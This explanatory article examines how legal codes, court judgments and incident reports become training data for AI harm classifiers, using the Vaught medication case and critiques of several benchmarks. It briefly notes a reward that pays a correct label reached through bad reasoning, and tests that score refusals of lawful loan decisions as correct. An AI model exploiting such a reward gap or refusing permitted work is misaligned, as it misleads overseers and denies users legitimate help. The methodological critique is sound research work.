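# Legal codes, court records and incident reports as training data for models of harm

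## What a harm model learns from, and what each kind of record contains

A harm model is a machine-learned model that takes a description of an act, an event or a text and outputs whether it is harmful, or how harmful it is. AI developers use such models to keep dangerous material out of their systems and to catch dangerous behaviour. What a model treats as harm depends largely on the labelled examples it learns from. Legislatures, courts and safety agencies have long sorted harmful acts and events for their own purposes, and researchers can turn their legal codes, judgments and incident reports into training data.

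Developers can use a harm model at several points in the life of an AI system. Before training, they can run it over the raw text and drop the documents that score high. Once the system is in service, the harm model can check each request and each answer, and block any that score above a threshold. It can also supply a reward during training, when it scores the system's answers and the training procedure adjusts the system to make answers with low harm scores more likely. The effects of an error depend on the use. If a text filter wrongly flags a toxicology textbook, the system won't learn from that book, while a wrongly blocked answer inconveniences one user. A faulty reward is probably the most serious case, since training then pushes the system towards whatever harms the harm model fails to detect.

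A training example has a description, usually some features, and a label. In an invented case, the description might read, "A warehouse driver knows that the brake on his forklift is failing, drives it anyway and breaks a colleague's foot." The features are properties of the case that a model can use: the driver knew of the fault, he did not want to hurt anyone, and the victim suffered a fracture. The label is the answer attached to the example. Depending on the example's source, it might be "prohibited", "severe injury" or the name of an offence.

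During training, the model receives the description and outputs a probability *p* that the label is "harmful". If the label is "harmful", the usual penalty is −ln *p*, which is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. If the label is "not harmful", the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*), which is 2.30 and 0.11 for the same two outputs. The procedure then changes the model's weights to lower the penalty. It does not check whether the label is correct, and the opposite label would move the weights in the opposite direction for the same description. It therefore matters a good deal who wrote the record and which question they were answering.

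### Statutes, judgments and incident reports

A legislature writes a statute in advance, defining a class of acts, such as theft or reckless killing, and setting a penalty for that class. The statute does not describe a particular event or victim.

A judgment comes after the event and decides one dispute between named parties. Where a judge writes reasons, the judgment normally contains a fact description, which states what the court found to have happened, and then the verdict. This format is convenient for dataset builders because the fact description comes already labelled with the verdict.

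An incident report records a harmful event or a near miss so that an organisation can learn from it or a regulator can carry out oversight. Hospital staff, companies and inspectors write these reports to describe what happened, not to determine guilt, and may well report an event in which nobody broke any law.

Most developers today get their labels by writing specifications and having humans or AI score the system's outputs against them, a practice described in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). Legal and safety records attract researchers as an alternative because they exist in bulk, carry public authority and, in the case of court records, have been tested in argument between people with something at stake. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) adds that a court opinion can settle a legal question verifiably, whereas surveys and hand-labelled "ethical"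 situations have no comparable authority behind them.

### Elements, mental states and proof

Lawyers break an offence into elements, the conditions that must all hold for an act to count as that crime. Theft requires, roughly, that someone takes property, that the property belongs to another person, that the owner has not consented, and that the taker means to deprive the owner of it. If any of these elements is missing, the act is not theft, though it may still be unpleasant.

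One element is usually a mental state, or *mens rea*: what the actor intended, knew, risked or neglected. Many American criminal codes follow the four grades of the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962. A hospital injection shows how they differ:

- **Purpose.** A nurse injects a lethal drug because she wants the patient dead.
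- **Knowledge.** She injects it for some other reason, practically certain that the patient will die.
- **Recklessness.** She is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the vial holds the wrong drug, and she goes ahead anyway.
- **Negligence.** She never notices that risk, although she should have. For a crime, her failure must be a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take.

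All four nurses make the same movements and all four patients die. A harm model that learns from criminal law therefore has to identify the mental state from the text, or it will give four different crimes the same label. Kolt and colleagues caution that intent and *mens rea* do not necessarily suit AI systems, so a harm model that relies on them could be unreliable when the actor described is software.

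Records also differ in their standard of proof. An American criminal court convicts only if the prosecution has proved every element of the offense beyond reasonable doubt. Most civil claims need only be more likely true than not, and internal incident reports have no fixed standard. In training data, a conviction is therefore fairly strong evidence that every element was present. An acquittal is weaker evidence that an element was absent, because the verdict is also "not guilty" when the prosecution could not prove an element that was present.

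### One death in Nashville

On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, went to fetch Versed, a sedative a doctor had ordered to calm a patient before a scan. She took vecuronium instead, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. She injected it and left. The patient, 75-year-old Charlene Murphey, died the next day. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of two crimes.

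Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022). Tennessee's statutes define reckless homicide as the reckless killing of another person. They define criminally negligent homicide, a lesser included offence, as criminally negligent conduct that results in death. Both offences require a death, and any conduct that causes it can qualify, so they differ only in the defendant's mental state.

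The argument at Vaught's trial was about what she had been aware of. Nobody seriously disputed the act, and the prosecution did not claim that she meant to kill. CBS News reported in *Former Tennessee nurse RaDonda Vaught found guilty in woman's death* that she freely admitted to several errors with the medication. She had passed over several warning signs, including that Versed is a liquid and vecuronium a powder. A prosecutor compared her to a drunken driver who kills a bystander, but said she was worse because it was as if she had driven with her eyes closed. Her lawyer, Peter Strianse, replied that she could not have "recklessly" disregarded warnings if she honestly believed she was holding the right drug.

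KFF Health News reports that the jury found Vaught not guilty of reckless homicide but guilty of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect. Juries do not write reasons, so the verdict came without a description of the facts from the court, but some of the reasoning can be inferred. Both homicide offences require that the defendant's conduct caused the death, so a jury with a reasonable doubt about causation should have acquitted on both. Unless the jurors compromised, as juries sometimes do, the acquittal on reckless homicide must therefore rest on the mental state. It is unknown whether they thought Vaught was unaware of the risk or only that the state had not proved her awareness.

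Ranking the charges by sentence makes failing to monitor Murphey after the injection look worse than negligently causing her death. For a defendant with no earlier convictions, the district attorney's office gave a range of three to six years for the neglect charge, which covered that failure, and one to two years for the homicide.

Most of the findings in the inspection record concern the hospital. After a complaint, inspectors made an unannounced visit between 31 October and 8 November 2018, ten months after the death. They recorded their findings in a *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a form from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. They found that the hospital had failed to ensure care in a safe setting and that its medication policies gave no guidance on how to monitor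 patients after a high-risk drug. They declared "immediate jeopardy", a label for dangers that threaten patients generally.

The inspectors described the act itself in far more detail than a criminal code could. The hospital pharmacy approved the order for Versed at 2:49 p.m. At 2:59 Vaught used an override meant for emergencies to take vecuronium from a computerised medicine cabinet. She had typed "VE" and picked the first drug on the list. The cabinet searched by generic name, so Versed, a brand name, did not come up. She was explaining something to a trainee at the time and did not recheck the name on the vial. A harm model could extract a dozen features from this account, most of them about equipment and routine. It could not extract a finding on recklessness or negligence, because the inspectors had no need to make one.

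They did use the word "neglect", which also appears in the verdict. The federal guidance they applied defines it as a failure to provide the goods and services necessary to avoid harm, and does not mention what the person knew or intended. The criminal charge was *gross* neglect of an impaired adult, and the prosecution had to prove it to a jury. A program that matched labels by their wording would treat the two kinds of neglect as the same.

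The hospital produced records as well. Vaught reported the mistake in its incident system that afternoon, yet Murphey's medical chart contained no entry for the injection. An internal safety notice sent eight days after the event described the vecuronium as "inadvertently retrieved and administered". The hospital set out its plan of correction on the inspection form, in a column next to the inspectors' findings. The plan opens with a statement that the hospital admits neither the facts nor the conclusions. It then lists changes: the hospital had taken vecuronium off the override list in March 2018, and staff would now have to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to reach such drugs in an override. The hospital had a financial stake in the plan because the findings had put its Medicare payments at risk. The payments continued once the agency accepted the plan, according to NewsChannel 5's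 *Vandy patient dies after nurse gives lethal dose of wrong drug*.

The records differ even on the cause of death. A physician who reported the death mentioned a possible medication error to the medical examiner's office, which treated the remark as hearsay and declined the case. The death certificate gave the cause as a brain bleed, the condition that had brought Murphey to the hospital. By the time of the trial, the county's chief medical examiner, Feng Li, had concluded that vecuronium killed her. He could not establish how much she had received, however, and said that a small dose might not have been lethal. A Vanderbilt neurologist testified that the brain injury alone was a possible cause. Murphey would therefore be listed under natural disease in a dataset built from death certificates and as a homicide victim in one built from verdicts.

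Outside the courtroom, the University of Florida Self-Insurance Program (2022), which works on liability and risk in health care, published a special report on the case with the line "RaDonda was NOT reckless — she was human." The jury had also declined to call her reckless, so the disagreement is only about whether a negligent mistake at work should be a crime. How much the hospital was to blame was also disputed. KFF Health News reported during the trial that a state investigator's testimony appeared to support the defence's claim of systemic failures. But Vanderbilt's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed its cabinet problems weeks before the error.

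A dataset builder could write one neutral description of that afternoon and pair it with each official answer. "Reckless homicide" would be labeled no, "criminally negligent homicide" yes, and "neglect" yes twice, under two definitions. These labels are consistent because they come from different questions and partly concern different actors. But if they are all reduced to "harmful" or "not harmful" for training, the model cannot recover those differences. At a minimum, each label needs to be stored with its source and the question its author was answering.

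| Source | Unit | Author | Label | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A class of acts | Legislature | Prohibited, with the name of the offence and a penalty range | Real events; how the rule applies to borderline facts |
| Judgment | One dispute | Judge or jury | Verdict on each charge or claim | Written reasons, where a jury decides; the difference between innocent and unproven; disputes that never reach a court |
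| Incident report | One event or near miss | Staff, company or inspectors | Type of event, severity, cause or rule breached | Usually any finding on the actor's mental state; a fixed standard of proof; events that nobody reported |

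## Experiments that build training data and tests from statutes

Statutes don't describe particular events, so researchers who build datasets from them need another source of cases. In several recent experiments, a language model invented the cases. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Compliance* for two European laws: the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates the handling of personal data. They then trained a model on the invented cases. Their paper gives enough detail to trace a label from the legal clause to the test score.

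### From a clause to a labelled case

Hu and colleagues stored each law as a tree. The root is the whole law, the branches are its chapters, articles and paragraphs, and the leaves are clauses that do not divide further. They joined the text along each path from root to leaf into one passage, called a seed. A leaf often makes no sense without the text above it. For example, one clause of the AI Act mentions only the search for a person suspected of a serious crime. The text above it shows that the clause is an exception to a ban on police use of real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places.

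For each seed, the team asked DeepSeek-V3.1, a large language model, for one "prohibited" case and one "permitted" case. Each case had to include the parties, the facts, the legal issues, the arguments and the jurisdiction, and the team told the model not to reveal in the facts whether anyone had broken the law. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the clause on suspects to write a case in which German police scan faces at Berlin Central Station for 48 hours to find a suspected human trafficker. A judicial authority has approved the operation, and the system deletes the data of everyone who does not match. The paper prints this case without its label, which was presumably "permitted". The method produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR.

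The seeds cover the whole of each law, including its procedural provisions. The AI Act, for example, also creates an advisory forum, amends older regulations on aviation security and farm vehicles, and sets the date it enters into force. Such articles forbid little or nothing, but the generator still had to write a "prohibited" case for each of their clauses.

The team then split the cases at random into equal halves for training and testing. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba. They first fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on worked examples, here chains of legal reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompt for these examples gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the label and asked it to explain why the case was prohibited or permitted, so Qwen3-8B learned from justifications written with the answer already known.

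Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model trains on rewards for its own answers. Each answer earned the reward

*R* = *F* × (*C* + 1/9)

where *C* is 1 if the final answer matches the label and *F* is 1 if the text follows the required layout; otherwise each is 0. A correct answer in the right layout earns 10/9, a wrong answer in the right layout earns 1/9, and a malformed answer earns nothing. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model answer the same case five times. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all five answers are well formed and three are correct. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each correct answer scores +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. If all five earn the same reward, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that case.

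Hu and colleagues define a valid answer as one whose reasoning names the relevant clauses and applies them correctly, but the reasoning has no effect on the reward. A model that reaches the right label through bad reasoning still receives the full 10/9.

### What the test scores measure

The table gives accuracy on the test half in per cent. Guessing would score about 50, because the two labels are equally common.

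| Model | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.41 | 65.42 |
| After fine-tuning | 63.66 | 75.69 |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.86 | 77.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote the cases | 59.03 | 64.03 |
| Llama Guard 3, a content filter | 48.34 | 48.22 |

Training raised accuracy by 10.45 points on the AI Act (88 more correct answers out of 842) and 11.85 points on the GDPR (60 more out of 506). Sampling error can't explain gains this large. Fine-tuning produced most of the gain, and reinforcement learning added only 27 correct answers on the AI Act and 8 on the GDPR. None of the ten models compared scored above 59.74% on the AI Act or 67.98% on the GDPR.

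An appendix reports the same experiment with a different starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its reinforcement learning rows match the main results to the last digit in every chapter, which is almost certainly a copying error. The fine-tuning rows differ, and their figures of 65.20% and 78.06% support the main finding.

The improvement on this test is probably real. It is harder to tell whether the model got better at applying the law, because DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the training and test cases. It was given each label first and wrote facts to fit it. If it misread a clause, or wrote "prohibited" cases whose facts break no rule, both sets contain wrong labels, and a model that learns the mistake scores higher.

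Patterns in the generator's writing could also reveal the label. The Berlin case mentions bias testing, strict data protocols and independent observers, none of which are in the seed. One printed example cannot show that DeepSeek-V3.1 tends to add such safeguards to its "permitted" cases, but if it does, a model could identify those cases from the safeguards without considering the law.

DeepSeek-V3.1's own scores cast doubt on the labelled cases it wrote. Given the facts without the label, it recovered the label for only 59% of the AI Act cases, not much better than guessing. Either the facts of many cases do not point clearly to one label, or DeepSeek-V3.1 applies the AI Act poorly and is therefore a poor choice for writing the cases. After training on its cases and explanations, the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.1 on the AI Act and 13 points higher on the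 GDPR. It seems more likely that Qwen3-8B learned how DeepSeek-V3.1 writes the two kinds of case, or stopped favouring one of the two answers, than that it learned to apply the law better, though it may have. The paper reports no experiment that separates these explanations. A classifier that only counts words would be a simple check, since a high score would suggest that the wording of the cases gives away the label.

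Hu and colleagues had three PhD students in computational linguistics and law rate 50 cases for each law from 1 to 5 on whether the case fitted the regulation, whether the story was plausible and whether it concerned AI safety. Every average was above 95% of the maximum score. The average for fit with the AI Act was 95.60%, or 4.78 out of 5, although one student gave 88.40% and the other two 99.20%. These ratings show that the cases read well and stay on topic. They are weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the students apparently did not have to choose "prohibited" or "permitted" from the facts alone. Having lawyers label the cases from only the facts would have tested this directly.

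The random split is also a problem. Every seed produces a pair of cases, and if one goes into training and the other into the test, the model is tested on a clause it has already trained on. The paper does not state whether the pairs stayed together, but its figures imply that they did not. The AI Act accuracies by chapter fit groups of 320, 125, 67, 55 and so on, which add up to exactly 842 test cases. If the pairs had stayed together, every group would have an even number of cases. This inference is fairly safe, and under a random split about half of the test cases would have their twin in the training set. That may not inflate the score, since the twin carries the opposite label and a model that only remembered it would answer wrongly. But the score is a poor guide to how the model would handle a clause it had not seen. Measuring that would have required keeping whole articles out of training.

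The same arithmetic casts doubt on the results for single chapters. Accuracy is only 54.40% in the column for Chapter II of the AI Act, which contains the outright bans and is the part closest to a list of harms. But that column has 125 test cases, and Chapter II is one article with about twenty clauses, enough for about forty cases across both halves, so the columns may be out of order.

Even a perfect score would not make this a good general model of harm. Both laws mainly impose duties on organisations that build, sell or use AI systems or that handle personal data. Neither contains a general definition of harm. A company can break them without hurting anyone, and most violent crimes fall outside both.

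The experiment's results contain evidence of the mismatch. Developers built Llama Guard to detect content such as violence and hate speech. A filter that found no such content in these cases and called them all safe would score exactly 50%, and Llama Guard scored 48%. GuardReasoner, another safety filter, scored 53% on the AI Act cases. Hu and colleagues later had their trained model write new AI Act cases around ordinary harmful prompts from four safety datasets, and GuardReasoner scored between 71% and 82% on those. It seems to recognise the harm in the prompts much better than the breach of the regulation.

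They also asked the trained model which chapter of the AI Act each existing prompt belonged to. It gave no chapter for 16% to 20% of them and put most of the others under penalties or prohibited practices. The penalties chapter sets fines for breaches of the other chapters, so assigning a prompt to it does not show why the prompt is harmful.

### Labels from regulators and from a questionnaire

An earlier project with the same lead author used a wider mix of sources. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 6,348 cases under the GDPR, the AI Act and HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Only some of these cases are real, although the paper describes them as real. They come from *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose 3,000 AI Act cases are all synthetic because nobody had yet decided a case under the Act.

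Li and colleagues built those 3,000 from an online compliance checker, a questionnaire that works out from a company's answers whether the AI Act permits its system, prohibits it or does not apply. They went through the possible combinations of answers, took the checker's result as the label and had the language model GPT-4o write a story to fit. This is less circular than letting GPT-4o choose the label itself, because fixed rules connect the facts to the label. But the stories tend to repeat the questionnaire. One describes police software that uses subliminal techniques and manipulation, then adds that it is not a general-purpose model, that its licence is open-source and that its provider is in a third country. A model that labels such a story is mostly answering the questionnaire again. Li and colleagues also found the stories incoherent in places.

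The GDPR cases have a different weakness, which is that a model could probably tell the labels apart by the type of text. The 2,462 "prohibited" cases are real and come largely from public trackers of enforcement decisions, which describe what a company did wrong. In one, Meta's Irish company stored users' passwords without encryption, although no outsider had access to them. The 675 "permitted" cases are synthetic stories and company privacy policies, which list what a company promises to do. A model that always answered "prohibited" would be right 78% of the time. The HIPAA cases come from court records and include both labels, but there are only 211, of which 19 are "prohibited".

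Training followed much the same steps as in the later project. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, wrote a chain of reasoning for each case. A verifier then checked whether the response was relevant to the case and reached the right result. Hu and colleagues describe the verifier only in outline, so it is unclear whether it could catch a bad argument for a correct answer. The reinforcement learning stage gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

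Average accuracy over the three laws rose to 88.29%, which the paper presents as a gain of 17.64 points, measured from Qwen2.5-7B. But the legal training started from OpenThinker-7B, a version of that model that other developers had already trained on mathematics, code and science. OpenThinker-7B scored 79.71%, so the legal training added 8.58 points. Reinforcement learning contributed less than one point of this. Judging by the percentages, it produced a net four extra correct answers in the whole test set, three on the GDPR and one on HIPAA.

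Hu and colleagues also tested for gains on other benchmarks. Scores rose by 2.05 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 8.98 points on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. They also rose by about 2 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With a smaller model, the MMLU gain was only 0.30 points. None of these benchmarks checks whether the model recognises or refuses harmful requests, so they do not show that the gains carry over to general safety.

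The gains do not seem to carry over even to other cases under the same law. Context Reasoner scored about 84% on its own AI Act cases, but *Safety Compliance* reports that it scored 57.24% on that paper's AI Act cases, no better than several models without any legal training. The tests differ in format, since one has two possible answers and the other has three, and unreliable labels in the newer test would lower every model's score. Still, the 27-point gap would be hard to explain if both tests mainly measured knowledge of the AI Act.

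### Penal articles as a checklist

A developer can put a statute's text in the prompt instead of training on it. Li and colleagues tried this with an automatic search for relevant clauses, and the results depended on the law. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 77.57% to 88.31% on the HIPAA cases but fell from 61.30% to 53.50% on the AI Act. Accuracy improved consistently when they supplied the applicable clauses from their own annotations, along with the roles of the parties. However, finding the right clause is a large part of legal work, and a model given the clause a company breached may be able to guess the answer from it.

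In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) used criminal law, which is closer to the everyday idea of harm. Their method does not train a model. They selected fourteen articles of the French Penal Code by hand and grouped them under five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud and the abuse of vulnerable people. A classifier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns each user prompt to one or more themes. The model under test answers the prompt as usual, then receives the relevant articles and is told to criticise its answer in light of them. Finally, it revises the answer.

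The researchers ran 1,000 adversarial prompts through three models and compared the method with Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. The baseline used only this critique and revision stage, repeated four times, without the training that normally follows. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers each judged harmful, with GPT-5's figure before the slash and Gemini's after it.

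| Model | Original answers | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 / 66.3 | 14.5 / 19.2 | 3.6 / 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 / 94.1 | 29.5 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 30.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3 / 66.0 | 14.9 / 19.2 | 5.0 / 6.8 |

Statutory AI left a smaller share of harmful answers than Constitutional AI in all six comparisons, by 7.7 to 12.5 percentage points. It was also faster, because it needs one round of revision and Constitutional AI ran four. Most of the improvement comes from asking a model to check and rewrite its answer, since Constitutional AI alone reduced the share of harmful answers by at least 42 points.

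It is unclear how much of the remaining advantage comes from the law, because Delage and colleagues report no control run in which the model gets the same instructions without the articles. The two methods also differ in other ways. The classifier has already identified the kind of wrongdoing to look for, which gives the model a targeted hint. The revision instruction forbids anything that might encourage harmful, unethical or illegal acts, "even in a fictional or creative context", and asks for an empathetic tone. The Penal Code contains no such instruction. The hint and the wording could plausibly account for the whole difference, and the published figures don't rule that out.

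The team leaves open whether the full articles are necessary or the theme names would be enough. They mention preliminary evidence in favour of the articles, especially for weaker models, but give no numbers. They also note that the judges often attributed success to the model identifying and refusing the harmful part of a request, which fits the idea that the classification accounts for much of the success. Runs with the theme names alone and with articles from an unrelated part of the code would each help settle the question.

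This method applies the articles more loosely than a court would. Article 226-13 punishes people who disclose confidential information they hold because of their profession, position or temporary assignment. That relationship of trust is an element of the offence, but the critique instruction has the model check only whether the answer could lead to a violation, "even minimally". A model that follows the instruction can object to almost any disclosure of private information, including disclosures the article doesn't cover, though this may be good for safety.

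The judging has weaknesses too. In explanations quoted in the paper, both judges refer to "Statutory AI" by name, so they apparently knew which method had produced which answer. Gemini also tended to reward answers that cited the law. A separate score was meant to account for usefulness, so that a safe but empty answer could lose marks. But in every row, this score and the share of harmful answers add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that usefulness never changed a result. The 1,000 prompts also exclude the roughly one-fifth of the source dataset that fitted none of the five themes, so the experiment can't show what happens when the selected articles don't cover a harmful request.

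### Risk taxonomies compiled from rules

Statutes can also supply the categories for a safety test while other people write the examples. The best-known attempt, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), presents a taxonomy of 314 AI risks drawn from 16 company policies and eight EU, US and Chinese government documents. Its compilers read the texts line by line, without using language models, and arranged the risks in a four-level hierarchy, with 45 categories on the third level and the 314 risks on the lowest.

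*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the taxonomy into 5,694 test prompts. Language models drafted the prompts and human experts revised them. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89% across the 22 models of that period.

Official texts are useful for such a test mainly because they add risks that researchers had overlooked. Zeng and colleagues compared the taxonomy's 45 third-level categories with three earlier safety benchmarks, the broadest of which covered 32. None of the three covered automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, although European, American and Chinese rules all address them. A statute also provides a public reason for including a category, which a researcher's intuition does not.

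The legal backing for many of the 314 third-level categories is thin. The two EU laws mention 23 of them, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven. Many of the others appear in recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims. European and American government texts also tend to be general, so much of the fine detail comes from company policies and Chinese regulations. The compilers produced 132 of the categories by crossing types of privacy violation with types of data, and types of discrimination with protected characteristics.

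A taxonomy also omits the conditions that a statute attaches to an activity. One AIR-Bench prompt asks the model to act as a bank's assistant and decide on a customer's loan application, and a refusal gets full marks. Under the AI Act, assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, which is lawful if the provider and the bank meet certain requirements. The test therefore treats a conditionally lawful use as one the model should refuse. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal. Models refused least often in such categories, including advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law, and probably not all of those answers were safety failures.

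Lists of this kind also go out of date. One of the eight government documents was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises AIR 2024 for being static, testing only single exchanges and not connecting its scores to the risk in actual use, though it credits the benchmark for being clear about whose values define harm. *Safety Compliance* partly avoids going out of date by using the clauses themselves as the taxonomy, so an amended law automatically yields new seeds.

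Neither approach determines what a vague clause covers. The AI Act restricts systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and someone still has to decide when persuasion becomes exploitation. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* places this rule under hate and toxicity, in the category "perpetuating harmful beliefs". A sales program that pressures a confused pensioner into a bad contract fits the clause well, but a test writer working from the category name would probably never think of it.

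## Collections of court judgments and the labels taken from them

A published judgment describes a real event and records an official decision about it, unlike a case invented from a statute. To turn a judgment into a training example, a researcher has to obtain the document, find the description of the facts, remove the court's reasoning and verdict, attach labels and decide how to handle names. Much of this work is clerical, but every step can lose cases or change what a label means.

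Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, went through most of these steps with Slovak criminal judgments. They wanted data for legal research and did not train a harm model, but a developer of one would face the same problems. In one judgment they reprint, two men quarrelled in a pedestrian zone in the town of Malacky in June 2022. One swung a shovel at the other several times, then hit him on the left side of the head with the metal end. The victim suffered a concussion, a five-centimetre cut on the forehead and a partly severed ear, and needed 20 days of treatment. The court convicted the attacker of attempted serious bodily harm under section 155 of the Criminal Code and sentenced him to three years in prison. In a training example, the quarrel, the blow and the injuries would make up the description, and the offence, the section and the sentence would be the labels.

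### Missing judgments

Slovakia publishes its court decisions online, in bulk files and through a search API. A separate statistical record lists 126,795 criminal verdicts for 2018 to 2022. Bendová and colleagues used this record to check how many judgments they were missing. They matched by docket number and court name, and found 98,500 judgments in the bulk files and another 15,742 through the API.

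The collection has no document for about a tenth of the verdicts. The paper's text gives the missing share as 9.94%, which is 100% minus the percentages for the two steps. Its table lists 13,931 missing verdicts, or 11.0%. The two steps add up to 114,242 judgments, but the table's total is 112,864, which leaves a difference of 1,378 unexplained. These may be duplicates or unusable files. The next step used the 112,864 judgments, so 11.0% is the better figure for what the final collection lacks.

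The losses were uneven. The match rate was above 90% for 40 of the 54 district courts, above 60% for another 13, and 12% for the last one. The team lists technical causes, such as corrupt files and limits on repeated requests, which have no obvious connection with the crimes but can still bias the collection. If the court with the 12% rate tries many drug cases, a model's training data will include too few of them. The team could detect this gap only because Slovakia has the separate record. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a language-model test built from 3,462 Chinese judgments, warns of a similar bias, because unpublished judgments cannot enter such a collection.

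### Finding the fact description

Slovak criminal judgments follow a fairly fixed order. The fact description comes after a phrase such as "is found guilty that" and ends at the word "thus". The legal definition of the offence, its name and the sentence come next. A program can use these phrases to locate the facts, but matching them is harder because Slovak courts tend to space out their letters, l i k e t h i s, and file conversion adds stray spaces and line breaks.

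Bendová and colleagues compared four methods of finding a passage in court judgments, using 400 judgments in which law students had marked the right passage. The first method used simple patterns, a short list of fixed phrases. The second used better patterns, which tolerated irregular spacing and included 40 different openings. The third used a language model, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, with a long prompt that included examples. The fourth combined the second and third, using the language model only for judgments in which the better patterns found nothing.

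| Method | Found a passage | Passage matched the students' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Better patterns | 97% | 89.5% |
| Language model | 98.75% | 91.75% |
| Combined | 99.5% | 92% |

The second column of figures, which counts a passage as a match if at least 95% of its characters agree, is more important for training data. Even with the combined method, about one extracted passage in thirteen failed to match the students' version by this measure. The language model's errors often involved stopping too early or continuing past the end of the passage. Continuing too far is worse because the text after "thus" is the court's legal description of the act, and a harm model given that text can take the label from it instead of inferring it.

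Invented text was a smaller problem. Only one of 100 sampled passages from the language model was less than 90% similar to the original. The team then replaced each output with the matching stretch of the judgment, so the collection contains only the court's own words. The whole procedure cost about 50 cents per thousand judgments.

The language model failed to process five of the 400 judgments. Some were too long, and others set off the provider's safety filter, probably because they mentioned drugs. Losing five cases hardly matters in a study of sentencing, but when the data is meant for a harm model, the filter removes examples because they describe harm. The share removed could be much higher in a collection of judgments on sexual offences, for example.

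The method also selects for convictions. Most of the opening phrases contain the word "guilty", and the prompt defines the passage as the act for which the court convicts the accused. Bendová and colleagues report that judgments without such a passage were usually procedural, such as acquittals. A dataset built with these tools would therefore contain very few acquittals, even if the courts had issued many.

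### CAIL2018 and the shortage of acquittals

Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built *CAIL2018* from Chinese criminal cases. They started with 5,730,302 documents from China Judgments Online, the official website for court documents, and kept 2,676,075 cases. Each case has a fact description and three kinds of label: the articles of law that the court applied, the charge and the prison term. The paper's sample case, which has a defendant called Hu, is labelled with article 234, a charge of "intentional injury" and a prison term of 12 months.

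Several of the filters limit what a harm model could learn from these cases. The team removed every case with more than one defendant, which excludes most gang crime and many frauds. They also removed charges and articles that appeared fewer than 30 times, such as insulting the national flag. They dropped the first 102 articles of the criminal code because these do not belong to a particular charge. Nearly all of them form the code's general part, which contains the rules on intent, negligence, mental illness and self-defence that can lead a court to treat two similar acts differently.

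The remaining cases are spread unevenly over 202 charges. The ten most common charges cover 79% of the cases and the ten rarest only 0.12%. This affects the results for charge prediction, the task of naming the offence from the fact description. A neural network reached 97.6% accuracy, but its average recall was 21.4%. Recall is the share of cases with a given charge that the model identifies, and the average weights all charges equally. So the network did well on frequent crimes but missed most cases of a typical rare one. An older method based on word counts had lower accuracy, 94.0%, but higher average recall, 56.2%. It might be the better choice for a harm model, since rare offences can be among the most serious.

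Nearly all the cases in CAIL2018 are convictions, partly because Chinese courts acquit far fewer than one defendant in a hundred. The format also contributes, because an acquitted defendant has no offence or prison term to record and the dataset has no label for "not guilty". A model can learn from CAIL2018 how theft differs from robbery, but not how theft differs from taking something with permission. *Beyond Guilt* (2024) describes how legal language models consequently assign a charge to every input.

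*Beyond Guilt* tried to fill the gap with invented acquittals. A language model altered real cases so that the defendant became innocent, for example because he had acted in self-defence, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning on these cases improved the predictions. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, later tested the fine-tuned model on the real acquittals in a set of 3,412 South Korean criminal judgments. It predicted a guilty verdict for 82.93% of those defendants, compared with 9.29% for the invented acquittals from the collection it had trained on.

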